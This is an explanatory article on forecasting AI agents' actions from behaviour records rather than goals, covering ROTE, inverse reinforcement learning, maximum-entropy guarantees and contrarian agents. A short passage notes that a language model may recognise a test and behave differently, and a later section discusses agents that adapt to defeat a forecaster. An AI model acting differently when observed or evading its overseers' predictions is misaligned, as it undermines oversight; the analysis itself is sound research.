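# Predicting AI agents' actions from observed behaviour without modelling their goals

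## What behaviour-based prediction is and why one would leave goals out

Behaviour-based prediction means forecasting what an agent will do next from a record of what it has done, without modelling what it wants. An agent here is a system that repeatedly faces a situation (a board position, a web page, a user's request) and takes an action. The idea is older than AI. The psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to predict animals' responses from physical stimuli alone, without reference to desires or beliefs. The closest method in machine learning is behaviour cloning, in which engineers train a network to reproduce recorded actions.

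The usual alternative is to predict an agent's actions from its goals. An observer who knows that a chess program is built to win can often guess its move without having watched it play. Researchers disagree about how much knowing an agent's goal improves predictions when the observer already has a good record of its behaviour. AI systems complicate this question because some of them can notice that someone is modelling them, or change because someone has modelled them.

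### The task and how to score it

The *forecaster* is the person or program that predicts the actions of a system, the *observed agent*. The forecaster has one or more *traces*. A trace here is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions in one run, along with the situations in which the agent took them. Given a new situation, the forecaster assigns a probability to each action open to the agent.

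The forecaster is in effect estimating the agent's *policy*, which Levine (2026) defines in *Math for AI Safety* as a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action from the history so far. The history includes everything the agent has seen and done, so an agent with a memory has a policy in this sense too. The policy covers every situation the agent could meet, including those that never came up in the observed trace.

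*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecaster of this kind, called ROTE. It shows a language model the observed steps and prompts it for many short Python programs that could have produced them. Each program picks one action in a given situation. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for noise, and splits ε among the other actions. It then weights each program by multiplying the probabilities assigned to the observed actions. If there are two possible actions, ε is 0.1, and the programs start out equally likely, a program that matches all ten recorded steps outweighs one that misses two of them by 81 to 1. To make a prediction, ROTE runs the best programs on the current situation and combines their outputs by weight. No step requires a reward or a list of candidate goals.

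The standard score for such forecasts is *log loss*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the action the agent took. It is measured in bits, and lower is better. The average log loss per action is the *cross-entropy*. For example, an agent might choose A in 8 of 10 cases and B in the other 2, while a forecaster gives A the same probability every time.

| Probability given to A | Loss when the agent takes A | Loss when it takes B | Average over the ten actions |
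|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 1.34 bits |

On this record of eight As and two Bs, a constant forecast of 0.8 for A does better than a coin toss, but an overconfident forecast can do worse than a coin toss, even though A was the more common choice. No constant forecast can bring the average loss below 0.72 bits per action, because that figure measures the variability of the record itself. A forecaster can go lower only by using the situations in which the agent acted. If both Bs came when the agent was short of time, a forecast that depends on the time left could bring the loss on this record close to zero.

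The figure of 0.72 also overstates the forecaster's skill, because the forecaster chose 0.8 after seeing the ten actions. An agent whose true rate of choosing A is 0.6 has about a one in six chance of choosing A at least eight times in ten. For that agent, the forecast of 0.8 has an average loss of 1.12 bits per action in the long run, which is worse than the coin toss. A reliable test therefore uses actions that the forecaster has not yet seen.

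### Forecasting by way of goals

The best-known description of the goal-based method is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers a person playing against a chess computer. In principle, the player could predict its moves from the physics of the circuits or by following the program line by line, but for a good chess program both are hopeless in practice. The player must instead work out which move would be most rational, given the rules and the aim of winning. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out the general method. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further those wants in the light of those beliefs. This does not always single out one move, but it reduces the options, since in a typical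 chess position perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves have anything to recommend them.

*Bayesian inverse planning* turns the recipe into a calculation. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), an agent moves through a small maze towards a goal object and incurs a small penalty for each step until it arrives. For each candidate goal, a planning algorithm calculates how good each move would be. The modelled agent favours better moves but doesn't always take the best one, and a single parameter sets how strongly it favours them. This gives the probability of a path given a goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal given the path, and a forecaster can use those probabilities to plan forward and predict the next move. Baker and colleagues call inferring goals from a path ill-posed, because many goals fit a short path and choosing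 between them requires strong prior assumptions about what agents tend to want.

A third technique, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) posed this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. The forecaster then predicts the agent's actions by solving for the policy that yields the most reward.

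These methods overlap with behaviour-based ones, because some work that draws inferences from an agent's behaviour also assumes its payoffs are known. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that shows how an observer can recover an agent's model of its surroundings from where its choices switch as conditions vary. The derivation works only because the observer already has the agent's utility function. Models of play in economic games often start with the payoff table too, and fit only the players' departures from the best choice.

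Behaviour-based predictions can also rely on unstated assumptions about goals. Dennett argued in 1971 that this was true of Skinner's predictions. A rat in a box with one bar and nothing else to do will press the bar, and anyone who assumes that it wants food would predict the same. The same doubt applies to ROTE, because a program that carries each toy to a chair looks much like a description of a goal. Jha and colleagues suggest that if beliefs are dispositions to act, then inferring an agent's internal states and the logic that links them is equivalent to inferring its beliefs.

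*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a system either as a "device", by its mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", by the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is, given the system's behaviour. A cruder test is enough for sorting prediction methods. A forecast is goal-based if the forecaster had to supply or infer a payoff to compute the probabilities.

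### The case for leaving goals out

The main argument comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and wants to infer both p and R from it.

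An observer cannot determine an agent's goal from its actions alone. An agent that always presses button A and never button B may be maximising a reward that is 1 for A and 0 for B, or minimising one that is −1 for A and 0 for B. In general, a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R act identically in every situation, so a record of behaviour can establish the policy without establishing the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more broadly that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner (a procedure that turns a reward function into a policy) produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy.

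Preferring the simplest explanation would probably not rule out these contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward together, and found that contrived explanations are short. Given the policy, a few extra lines can define a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, plus a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward. Flipping the sign of both reward and planner adds almost no length. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify exactly how much and where the agent is biased. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point informally and do not prove it, and their results on simplicity assume a programming language in which operations such as changing a sign are short. Their proof that the goal is underdetermined does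 not depend on that argument or that assumption.

In this result, the observer already knows the agent's complete policy and can predict every action without error, yet still cannot tell what the agent wants, so more observation would not help. Within the situations that the policy covers, a forecaster can therefore predict perfectly without knowing the goal, and observed behaviour cannot confirm any goal the forecaster adds.

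The argument does not show that goal-based forecasts are inaccurate. A maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R behave the same in every situation, including those no one has observed, so a forecaster who uses R only to calculate predictions will be just as accurate after picking the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann were worried instead about a machine that infers a person's reward function and then acts on it, where a flipped sign would be disastrous.

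Leaving goals out also has practical advantages. Inverse planning has to run a planner for each candidate goal, which takes more computation as the number of goals and agents grows. It also goes wrong when the agent is not rational in the way the planner assumes. Dennett accepted in 1971 that when a person proves too erratic for the intentional stance, an observer with enough evidence about their response patterns does better to predict from those patterns. In the experiments by Jha and colleagues, ROTE predicted the next move in a grid game more accurately than a method that inferred goals and beliefs, both for scripted agents and for human players. The comparison favoured ROTE because the scripted agents followed short hand-written programs and the human players acted out the same scripts.

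### What goals are good for

The argument for modelling goals is that they compress behaviour and carry over to new situations. For example, an agent crossing a grid of 100 squares towards one corner has a policy with 100 entries, but its goal is a single square. A wall across the middle would change many of the entries but not the goal. Ng and Russell accordingly called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes in explaining inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the point in their own introduction.

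In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. If someone moves the bar an inch further away, a forecaster who has recorded only bodily movements must predict that the mouse will take four steps and poke its nose at the air, but one who thinks it wants the food will expect a fifth step. In *True Believers*, he compares a human with a Martian who can compute the path of every particle. Both overhear a woman on the telephone agree that her husband will bring his boss to dinner and pick up some wine. The human predicts at once that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way.

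Attributing goals to a system can also mislead forecasters in new situations. A thermostat switches on its output when the room gets cold. Levine considers wiring that output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that the thermostat keeps chilling the room as the temperature drops. A forecaster who had noted only the temperatures at which it switched on would predict this correctly, but one who assumed it wanted a warm room would not. Unlike the mouse, the thermostat doesn't adjust its actions when they stop working.

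A short program, like a goal, can also compress behaviour and help predict it in a new environment, so a predictor that leaves out goals doesn't have to rely on a long table of past actions. Jha and colleagues let ROTE observe a scripted agent for 20 steps, moved the agent to a different environment, and had ROTE predict the next ten actions with the programs it had already inferred. ROTE's accuracy fell but stayed above that of the other methods, including one that infers goals. Modelling goals doesn't guarantee accurate predictions in new environments either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well behavioural data can predict even a goal-directed agent in environments where it hasn't been observed.

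### Three cases

How far a record can be trusted depends on what has changed since someone made it.

**Nothing relevant has changed.** The agent has the same policy and meets the same kinds of situation as before. The forecaster's only problem is having too little data, as with the agent whose true rate was 0.6, and more data steadily reduces that problem.

**The situation has changed for reasons unconnected with the forecaster.** This is called *environment shift*. Examples are the mouse's bar, the thermostat's wiring, and a website that changes its layout while a software agent is using it. The agent's policy may be unchanged, but the record of its behaviour does not cover the situations that now matter.

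**The agent's behaviour has changed because of the forecaster.** This is *adaptation to the forecaster*, and it can come about in several ways.

One way a forecaster can affect an agent's behaviour is through the agent's own reasoning. Dennett noted that the best move for a chess computer may depend on whether it has information that its opponent cannot see four moves ahead. Levine discusses programs that read one another's source code, or run the other program to see what it will do before choosing an action. A language model that recognises a test and behaves differently in it is another example. In such cases the agent's policy need not change, because the forecaster, or some sign of the forecaster, is already one of its inputs. A record of behaviour made without that input doesn't show how the agent responds to it.

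An agent may also learn during the interaction. Suppose the agent from the table is playing a game in which it loses whenever the forecaster guesses correctly. After losing repeatedly with A, it shifts until it plays A only 2 times in 10. The forecast of 0.8 for A had an average log loss of 0.72 bits per action on the old record, and now has one of 1.92. If the forecaster updates, the agent has a reason to shift again.

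The remaining route is retraining. A developer sees a forecast that the agent will take some unwanted action, changes the training to prevent it, and releases a new version. The old traces then come from a system that is no longer in use, even if the agent never had any information about the forecaster.

These routes differ in how the change appears. Reasoning can alter the next action with no warning in the trace, learning tends to appear as a drift over many rounds, and retraining usually comes with a version number and a date. A rise in loss from 0.72 to 1.92 bits looks the same whether a website changed its layout or the agent learned to avoid being guessed, so the forecaster can't identify the cause from the loss alone. To test whether the agent is responding to the forecasts themselves, the forecaster can withhold them in a random selection of runs. A change in the environment will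 raise the loss in all runs alike, whereas a reaction to seeing the forecast will raise it only in runs where the agent could see one.

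## Maximum-entropy prediction and what it guarantees

Sometimes a forecaster has only a few summary figures about an agent, such as how often it asks for help or its average time on a task. Many policies would produce the same figures. The *principle of maximum entropy* selects one forecast, the most spread-out probability distribution that agrees with those figures. The physicist E. T. Jaynes introduced the principle in 1957. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* recounts how he saw that the entropy of thermodynamics and the entropy Claude Shannon had defined for information follow from the same logic.

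Shannon's entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. It is also the lowest average log loss that any forecaster can reach when predicting an agent that draws its actions from that distribution. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) gives the example of a die. Someone with no measurements should assign each face a probability of 1/6, and a known average would change those probabilities.

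### Deriving a forecast from an average

Suppose an agent picks effort level 1, 2 or 3 on each task, and the forecaster knows only that its average level so far is 2.5. The forecaster chooses the probabilities of the three levels, p(1), p(2) and p(3), to maximise entropy while keeping their sum equal to 1 and the average p(1) + 2p(2) + 3p(3) equal to 2.5.

The method of Lagrange multipliers adds each condition to the entropy with an unknown weight, here α and λ. Natural logarithms shorten the algebra and don't affect the answer.

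L = −Σ p(k) ln p(k) + α(Σ p(k) − 1) + λ(Σ k p(k) − 2.5)

At the maximum, a tiny change in any one probability leaves L unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each p(k) is zero:

−ln p(k) − 1 + α + λk = 0

Solving for p(k) gives exp(α − 1) × exp(λk). The first factor is the same for every effort level and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing Z for the sum of exp(λk) over the three levels gives the exponential form:

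p(k) = exp(λk) / Z

Each step up in effort therefore multiplies the probability by the same number, x = exp(λ). The condition on the average becomes (1 + 2x + 3x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 2.5, which simplifies to x² − x − 3 = 0 and has the positive solution x ≈ 2.303. The three probabilities are in the ratio 1 to 2.303 to 5.303, so the forecast is about 0.116 for level 1, 0.268 for level 2 and 0.616 for level 3. Entropy is strictly concave, so this stationary point is the maximum.

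The derivation is the same with several measured statistics. Each statistic gets its own multiplier, and the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of the sum of its statistics, weighted by their multipliers.

### The worst-case guarantee

Under this forecast, the loss is 3.11 bits when the agent chooses effort 1, 1.90 bits for effort 2 and 0.70 bits for effort 3. Each step up in effort lowers the loss by the same 1.20 bits, so the average loss depends only on the average effort. The expected loss is therefore 1.30 bits per action for every agent that averages 2.5, whether it splits its choices evenly between efforts 2 and 3 or never chooses effort 2.

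The table compares this forecast with two others. The narrower forecast also has an average of 2.5, but its maker guessed that the agent rarely picks level 1. All losses are in bits per action.

| Agent's true probabilities for 1, 2, 3 | Average effort | Maximum-entropy forecast | Narrower forecast (0.05, 0.40, 0.55) | Uniform forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.30 | 1.09 | 1.58 |
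| 0.116, 0.268, 0.616 | 2.5 | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.58 |
| 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.30 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.82 | 1.58 |

The narrower forecast gains 0.21 bits if the guess is right and loses 0.43 bits if the agent avoids level 2. No forecast can guarantee an expected loss below 1.30 bits for every agent that averages 2.5. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) prove the general result that the maximum-entropy forecast minimises the worst-case expected log loss over all distributions that meet the constraints. They credit Topsøe with describing this connection in 1979.

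When the constraints fix the averages of the measured statistics, the maximum-entropy forecast has the same expected log loss against every allowed distribution, because its exponential form makes the log loss a linear function of those statistics. That expected loss equals the forecast's entropy. If the agent's true distribution is the maximum-entropy one, any other forecast has at least this expected loss, because no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. This proves that no other forecast has a lower worst-case expected loss.

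Grünwald and Dawid model this as a game between a decision maker and "Nature", which picks the true distribution without regard to the forecast. The bound still holds if an agent reads the forecast and switches to another allowed distribution, because the forecast has the same expected loss under all of them.

The result holds for log loss, and other scoring rules require different forecasts. Suppose the forecaster must name a single action and is scored only on the share of correct guesses. Any agent with an average of 2.5 picks level 3 at least half the time, so always naming 3 is right at least half the time, and no other rule can guarantee more. Grünwald and Dawid define a separate entropy for each scoring rule. Among distributions with an average of 2.5, the entropy for correct guesses is highest at (0, 0.5, 0.5). That distribution would be a very bad forecast under log loss, because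 the loss would be infinite if the agent chose level 1 even once.

They also decline to recommend maximum entropy as a rule of inference. Planning for the worst case has its own problems, and maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. The theorem still holds, but these points matter for a forecaster who has reason to think some of the allowed distributions are more likely than others, since protection against the worst case does not use that knowledge.

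### When the agent's behaviour changes

The same straight line gives the expected loss after the agent changes. For the forecast made at an average of 2.5, the expected loss rises by 1.20 bits for each unit the average falls. Once the average drops below about 2.26, the forecast does worse than a uniform guess, which has a loss of 1.58 bits. At an average of 1.5, the forecast's expected loss is about 2.50 bits. A higher average lowers the loss, which falls to 0.70 bits if the agent always picks level 3. Measurement error has the same effect as a change in the agent. If the forecaster measured 2.5 but the true average was 2.3, the expected loss is 1.54 bits.

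An agent can therefore adapt without increasing the forecaster's loss if the measured statistic stays the same, but the guarantee no longer holds if the statistic changes. Even if the agent reads the forecasts and rearranges its choices in response, the loss over a run is 1.30 bits per action as long as its efforts on that run average 2.5, whatever the order of the actions.

The theorem gives no reason to expect an adapting agent to keep its average the same. Something outside the agent might keep the average constant, such as a fixed budget of effort that the agent always uses up. An agent that could choose freely and gained from surprising the forecaster would lower its effort. The forecaster could then measure the new average and bring the expected loss back to 1.30 bits, but only after the agent had stopped adapting and the forecaster had enough new observations.

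This robustness also limits how well the forecast can do. If an agent strictly alternates between levels 2 and 3, its next action can be predicted perfectly from its last one, but a forecast made from the average alone still incurs a loss of 1.30 bits per action. To do better, the forecaster has to measure a statistic that depends on the order of the actions.

### Wolpert's predictive game theory

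The formula exp(λk) / Z also describes an agent that receives a payoff of k for effort k and favours actions with higher payoffs with strength λ. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, and the forecaster in the worked example did not have to choose between them because it had measured average effort directly. In games, researchers have usually applied maximum entropy to payoffs instead, which brings the agents' goals back into the model.

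David Wolpert's *Information Theory* considers an outside observer of a game who knows each player's average payoff and utility function, the rule that assigns a payoff to every combination of moves. The observer wants to infer the players' *mixed strategies*, the probabilities with which they choose their moves. If the strategies of a player's opponents are known, the maximum-entropy prediction gives each of that player's moves a probability proportional to exp(β × the move's expected payoff). When β is zero, every move is equally likely. As β grows without limit, the players' strategies approach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

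In *A Predictive Theory of Games*, Wolpert objects that game theorists usually make predictions by choosing an equilibrium concept and treating every combination of strategies that doesn't satisfy it as impossible. He argues that a scientist predicting a game should treat it like any other physical system and turn incomplete information into a probability distribution over what might be true. A mixed strategy is already a probability distribution, so the result is a distribution over distributions.

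The calculation starts with an *entropic prior*, which gives each combination of mixed strategies a probability proportional to exp(α × its entropy), where α is a positive constant. More random play therefore starts out more probable. The scientist then uses Bayes' rule to update this prior with what is known about the game, for example that each player does about as well against these opponents as a player of a certain skill would. Averaging over all the strategies that remain possible gives a probability for every combination of moves.

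In Wolpert's theory, the forecast allows for imperfectly rational players unless the scientist knows that the players are perfectly rational. Players' moves can also be correlated in the forecast even though they choose independently. If the scientist knows that the drivers in a town all keep left or all keep right, but not which, the forecast gives each convention half the probability. Learning which side one driver uses then tells the scientist which side the others will use. To predict a single combination of strategies, a scientist must also specify how bad different errors would be, so the predictions of two scientists with the same information may differ. Economists had already used the exponential formula as an equilibrium concept, the *quantal response equilibrium*. In Wolpert's theory, it approximates the most probable combination of strategies, and the approximation may be poor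 in games with few players.

These forecasts are goal-based, because the scientist has to supply the utility functions. Wolpert also shows that any mixed strategy is the most probable one for some choice of function in place of the payoffs. The exponential formula therefore gives a testable prediction only once the scientist has committed to particular payoffs. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly found that any policy fits any reward if the planner is free to vary.

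Wolpert assumes that the players carry no information from one instance of the game to the next. His main evidence for the entropic prior is the success of statistical physics in a vast number of experiments. Gas molecules don't react to a physicist's predictions, so that success gives little support to forecasts about players who learn that someone is predicting them.

### Inverse equilibrium: players with unknown preferences

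*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013) requires only a list of measurable quantities that might matter to the players, not their payoffs. For drivers choosing routes home, these might be travel time, distance, fuel and time spent stationary. The paper assumes that a driver's utility is a weighted sum of these quantities, with unknown weights.

Waugh and colleagues constrain the prediction using what they call a player's regret, the utility the player could have gained by switching choices. For example, a player might switch to the bridge whenever they would have taken the tunnel. From the observed outcomes, the forecaster can work out how much time, distance and fuel this would have saved on average. Any set of weights on those quantities turns the savings into a gain in utility. The constraint requires that, for every possible set of weights, players could gain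 no more from their best switch under the predicted behaviour than under the observed behaviour. Because this covers all weights, the forecaster doesn't need to know the right ones. If the players are at or near an equilibrium under their true preferences, the predicted behaviour is at least as close to one as the observed behaviour.

Many predictions satisfy this requirement, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy. Their Lemma 2 applies a theorem of Grünwald and Dawid to show that, of all these predictions, this one has the smallest worst-case log loss over the true behaviours that meet the same requirement. The guarantee therefore still holds if the players change how they play, or even coordinate, provided that they don't forgo larger gains than before.

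Goals enter the method through the list of quantities and through the assumption that players prefer to give up little of what they could gain. Waugh and colleagues accept that there is little hope of predicting unmotivated agents in a new game, but their method can handle changes that a table of past actions can't. They simulated seven drivers with four routes each, which makes more than 16,000 possible outcomes. Their method came close to its best performance after 16 observations, whereas a forecast from smoothed outcome frequencies overtook it only after about 10,000. When they added a new road to the simulated city, the method's log loss was 3.09, against 4.18 for a standard statistical classifier, about 6.8 for a uniform guess and about 2.7 for the true probabilities.

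Waugh and colleagues also used records of real behaviour from a market-entry experiment at Harvard, in which groups of four students repeatedly decided whether to open a business whose payoff fell as more of them entered. With expected payoff as the only input, the method predicted the students' choices better than the classifier at every sample size. When they added summaries of past play, such as how often each action had occurred and what it had earned, both methods improved and the gap between them narrowed. With little data, the classifier did best. In this game, the history of play provided much of the predictive information that the strategic model had contributed.

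Their last data set covered six hotel chains in 40 Texas counties over 15 years. In more than 80% of quarters, no chain opened or closed a hotel. The classifier's log loss was 2.6% lower than that of a forecast that used only the overall frequencies, and the inverse-equilibrium method's was 6.3% lower. The two methods were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, so the whole difference between them came from predicting which chain it would be.

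### Maximum causal entropy: agents that act over time

A series of actions is harder to predict because the agent's surroundings also add randomness. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) handles this by separating the agent's choices from its surroundings. The forecaster measures totals along the observed traces, such as miles of motorway driven, and finds the policies that would reproduce those totals on average. The forecaster then picks the one whose choices are most random, given only what the agent could have known at each step.

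Maximum-entropy prediction needs to separate the agent's choices from randomness in the environment. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The first always leads to the same room, and behind the second a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms. If the forecaster has measured nothing, maximising entropy over complete paths gives each of the three paths a probability of one third. The second door then gets a probability of two thirds, only because the coin toss splits it into two paths. Maximising the entropy of the choice alone gives each door a probability of one half. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the general result that the entropy of a path is the entropy of the environment's transitions plus the entropy of the agent's choices, and that a forecaster should maximise only the second part.

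The multipliers on the measured totals then act as the weights of a reward function, and the predicted policy is the one that a somewhat random planner would follow under that reward. The same calculation therefore gives the forecaster both a policy and a reward. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) applied the approach to over 100,000 miles of taxi driving, weeks of people walking indoors, and play in multi-player games. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to games with so many players that each responds only to the crowd as a whole.

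*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines what happens to the inferred reward when the agent doesn't behave as the model assumes. The inference is robust to a wrong assumption about how random the agent is, but to no other error. Forecasts in the same environment can still be accurate when the reward is wrong, because the policy still reproduces the measured totals.

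*Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) agrees with the answer that maximum causal entropy gives in a simple case, but argues that the reasons Ziebart and colleagues offered for the principle need further support.

### Tests on people and monkeys

In *Maxent in Experimental 2×2 Population Games*, Xu and Wang (2012) checked how close human play comes to maximum entropy. They used data from experiments by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, in which 864 students at the University of Bonn played 12 games. The students formed 108 groups of eight, with four in each of two roles. In each of 200 rounds, students were randomly paired with someone in the other role and chose between two actions. Xu and Wang recorded how many of the four players in each role chose the first action, which gives 25 possible outcomes per round.

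For each group, they measured the two average rates of choosing the first action and derived the maximum-entropy distribution from them. Because these averages were the only constraints, the distribution is the one that would arise if all eight players chose independently at the measured rates. The calculation did not use payoffs. The entropy of the observed outcomes was 2% below the prediction on average and 11% below it in the worst group.

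The predictions matched individual outcomes less well. In 27 of the 108 groups, the distribution differed from the predicted one at the 5% significance level, whereas chance alone would produce about five such groups. Xu and Wang caution that the test is only approximate when some outcomes are rare. In the groups that deviated, outcomes clustered more tightly around the average than predicted. Players with different fixed habits would produce such clustering even if they chose independently, so Xu and Wang limit their claim to group outcomes. The averages used to make the predictions also came from the same sessions being predicted. The study therefore supports the predicted shape of the distribution when the correct averages are supplied, but does not test whether averages from earlier sessions would predict later play.

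DeDeo, Krakauer and Flack (2010), in *Inductive Game Theory and the Dynamics of Animal Conflict*, went further in doing without payoffs. They inferred the animals' strategies from a record of who fought when, whereas game theorists who study animal conflict normally assume what the animals are fighting over and work out the best strategy. They logged 1,096 fights among 48 mature pigtailed macaques in a large compound, in 158 hours of observation over four months.

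They first asked whether one monkey's presence in a fight made another more or less likely to appear in the next. To separate this influence from some monkeys' tendency to fight a lot, they compared the record with versions in which they had shuffled the order of the fights. They made the same comparison for pairs, asking how two monkeys' presence in one fight changed the chance that a third would join the next. They used the differences directly as the monkeys' decision rules.

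DeDeo and colleagues then simulated three kinds of rule, in which monkeys responded to individuals, responded to pairs, or decided in pairs how to respond to an individual. Each rule had two versions for handling conflicting signals from members of the last fight. In the cautious version, a monkey joined only if every relevant signal favoured joining. In the other, one signal was enough. When monkeys responded only to individuals, the simulated fights rarely involved more than three animals. Three of the other four versions produced fights that spread to almost the whole group. Only the cautious version of the rule in which monkeys responded to pairs matched the real distribution of fight sizes.

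This model also reproduced other features of the record, such as how often particular monkeys and pairs appeared in fights, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.80. When DeDeo and colleagues reassigned the rules to monkeys at random, the correlations fell to 0.20 or less. The model fitted the most and least powerful monkeys worst, which suggests that those monkeys followed other rules. Because the rules came from the same records used in the comparison, the results show that rules without payoffs can account for the group's pattern of conflict, but not how well they would forecast the next fight. DeDeo and colleagues distinguish their model from a maximum-entropy one because theirs describes a process in which each fight influences the next.

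### The choice of statistics

The standing objection to maximum entropy is that the forecast depends on which statistics someone decided to measure. In the macaque results, a forecaster who had recorded only how individuals influence one another would have predicted small fights, while one who had recorded pairs would have predicted the large ones too. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) describes the same objection in physics. Fixing the average energy of a system gives the correct distribution, but also fixing the variance of the energy gives a different one, so physicists seem to have chosen the constraint they already knew would work.

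In the effort example, the forecast with no measurements is uniform, and its worst-case loss is 1.58 bits. Knowing the average lowers that to 1.30. If the forecaster also knows that the agent never picks level 1, the forecast becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the loss is 1.00. If instead the agent never picks level 2, the forecast is (0.25, 0, 0.75) and the loss is 0.81. Each true statistic shrinks the set of agents that the forecaster has to guard against, so an extra one can lower the guaranteed loss but never raise it.

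Defenders of maximum entropy accept that the choice of constraints needs its own justification. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) acknowledges that the method has failed in some applications and holds that constraints should express the information relevant to the problem. Knowing which variables are relevant determines the form of the distribution, and measurement supplies the numerical values. *Entropic Inference* (2012) adds that judgements of relevance are subjective but can still be right or wrong, depending on whether the resulting predictions succeed.

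Waugh and colleagues defend their own constraints more specifically. If the players are rational by the paper's definition and the forecaster knows nothing about the weights, then for any prediction that violates the constraints, players with some possible set of preferences would like it less than their actual behaviour. Estimating the statistics in these constraints also takes few observations. Their bound requires about 415 independent observations to measure 100 statistics to within a tenth of their largest possible value with 95% confidence, and about 645 to measure 10,000. A forecaster can also treat each measurement as approximate, which spreads out the forecast and reduces the damage from errors.

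However, each added statistic must stay the same for the guarantee to hold, which is a risk when the agent may change. The forecaster who relied on the agent never picking level 1 suffers an infinite loss the first time it does, while the forecaster who knew only the average loses 3.11 bits. When the agent is likely to adapt, it may be better to choose statistics it can't easily change, even if others describe its past behaviour more closely.

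A forecaster that interacts with the agent also affects the statistics it relies on. *Modeling and Optimization of Human-machine Interaction Processes via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2019) builds a maximum-entropy model of a person from averages recorded while the person used a machine that followed one particular policy. The model is meant to help find a better policy for the machine, but once the machine adopts that policy, the person is responding to different behaviour and the old averages may no longer hold.

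## What theorems promise against an agent that tries to defeat the forecaster

A *contrarian* is an agent that works out what the forecaster will predict and then does something else. The maximum-entropy guarantee no longer holds once a contrarian changes the measured averages, but other theorems don't depend on them. Some show that no forecaster can succeed against every agent, and others guarantee a limit on a forecaster's loss whatever the agent does.

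### The contrarian and the race to compute

The philosopher Scriven made the classic argument in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He started from predictions that fail because people learn of them. An insurer that refuses to cover a careless driver reveals that it expects another crash, and the driver may then take more care and prove it wrong. Scriven argued that a prediction can fail this way even if the forecaster keeps it secret, because an agent that can repeat the forecaster's calculation can work out the forecast itself.

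Scriven assumes an agent that chooses rationally between two or more actions and cares more about proving the forecast wrong than about which action it takes. The agent must also know what information the forecaster has, and be able to work out everything this information implies about its choice before acting. If the information implied that the agent would take action A, the agent would deduce this and take another action. The information therefore either contains an error or implies no forecast. Scriven adds that such an agent is easy to build, since a programmer can write the motive into a computer and give it the forecaster's data.

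An agent could also evade prediction by choosing uniformly at random among its n actions, which leaves the forecaster right one time in n on average. If the agent instead works out the forecast and takes a different action, the forecaster is never right. The advantage over choosing at random is largest with two actions and shrinks as the number of actions grows.

Scriven considered the reply that an onlooker who knows the forecast can easily predict a contrarian agent, because the agent will always do something else. If the agent has only two actions, this tells the onlooker which one it will take, but the method works only while the agent doesn't know the onlooker's information or doesn't care about proving the onlooker wrong. If the agent has many actions, ruling out one still leaves most of them possible. A contrarian also can't prove every forecaster wrong if their predictions cover all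 its actions, as when ten forecasters each name a different one of ten.

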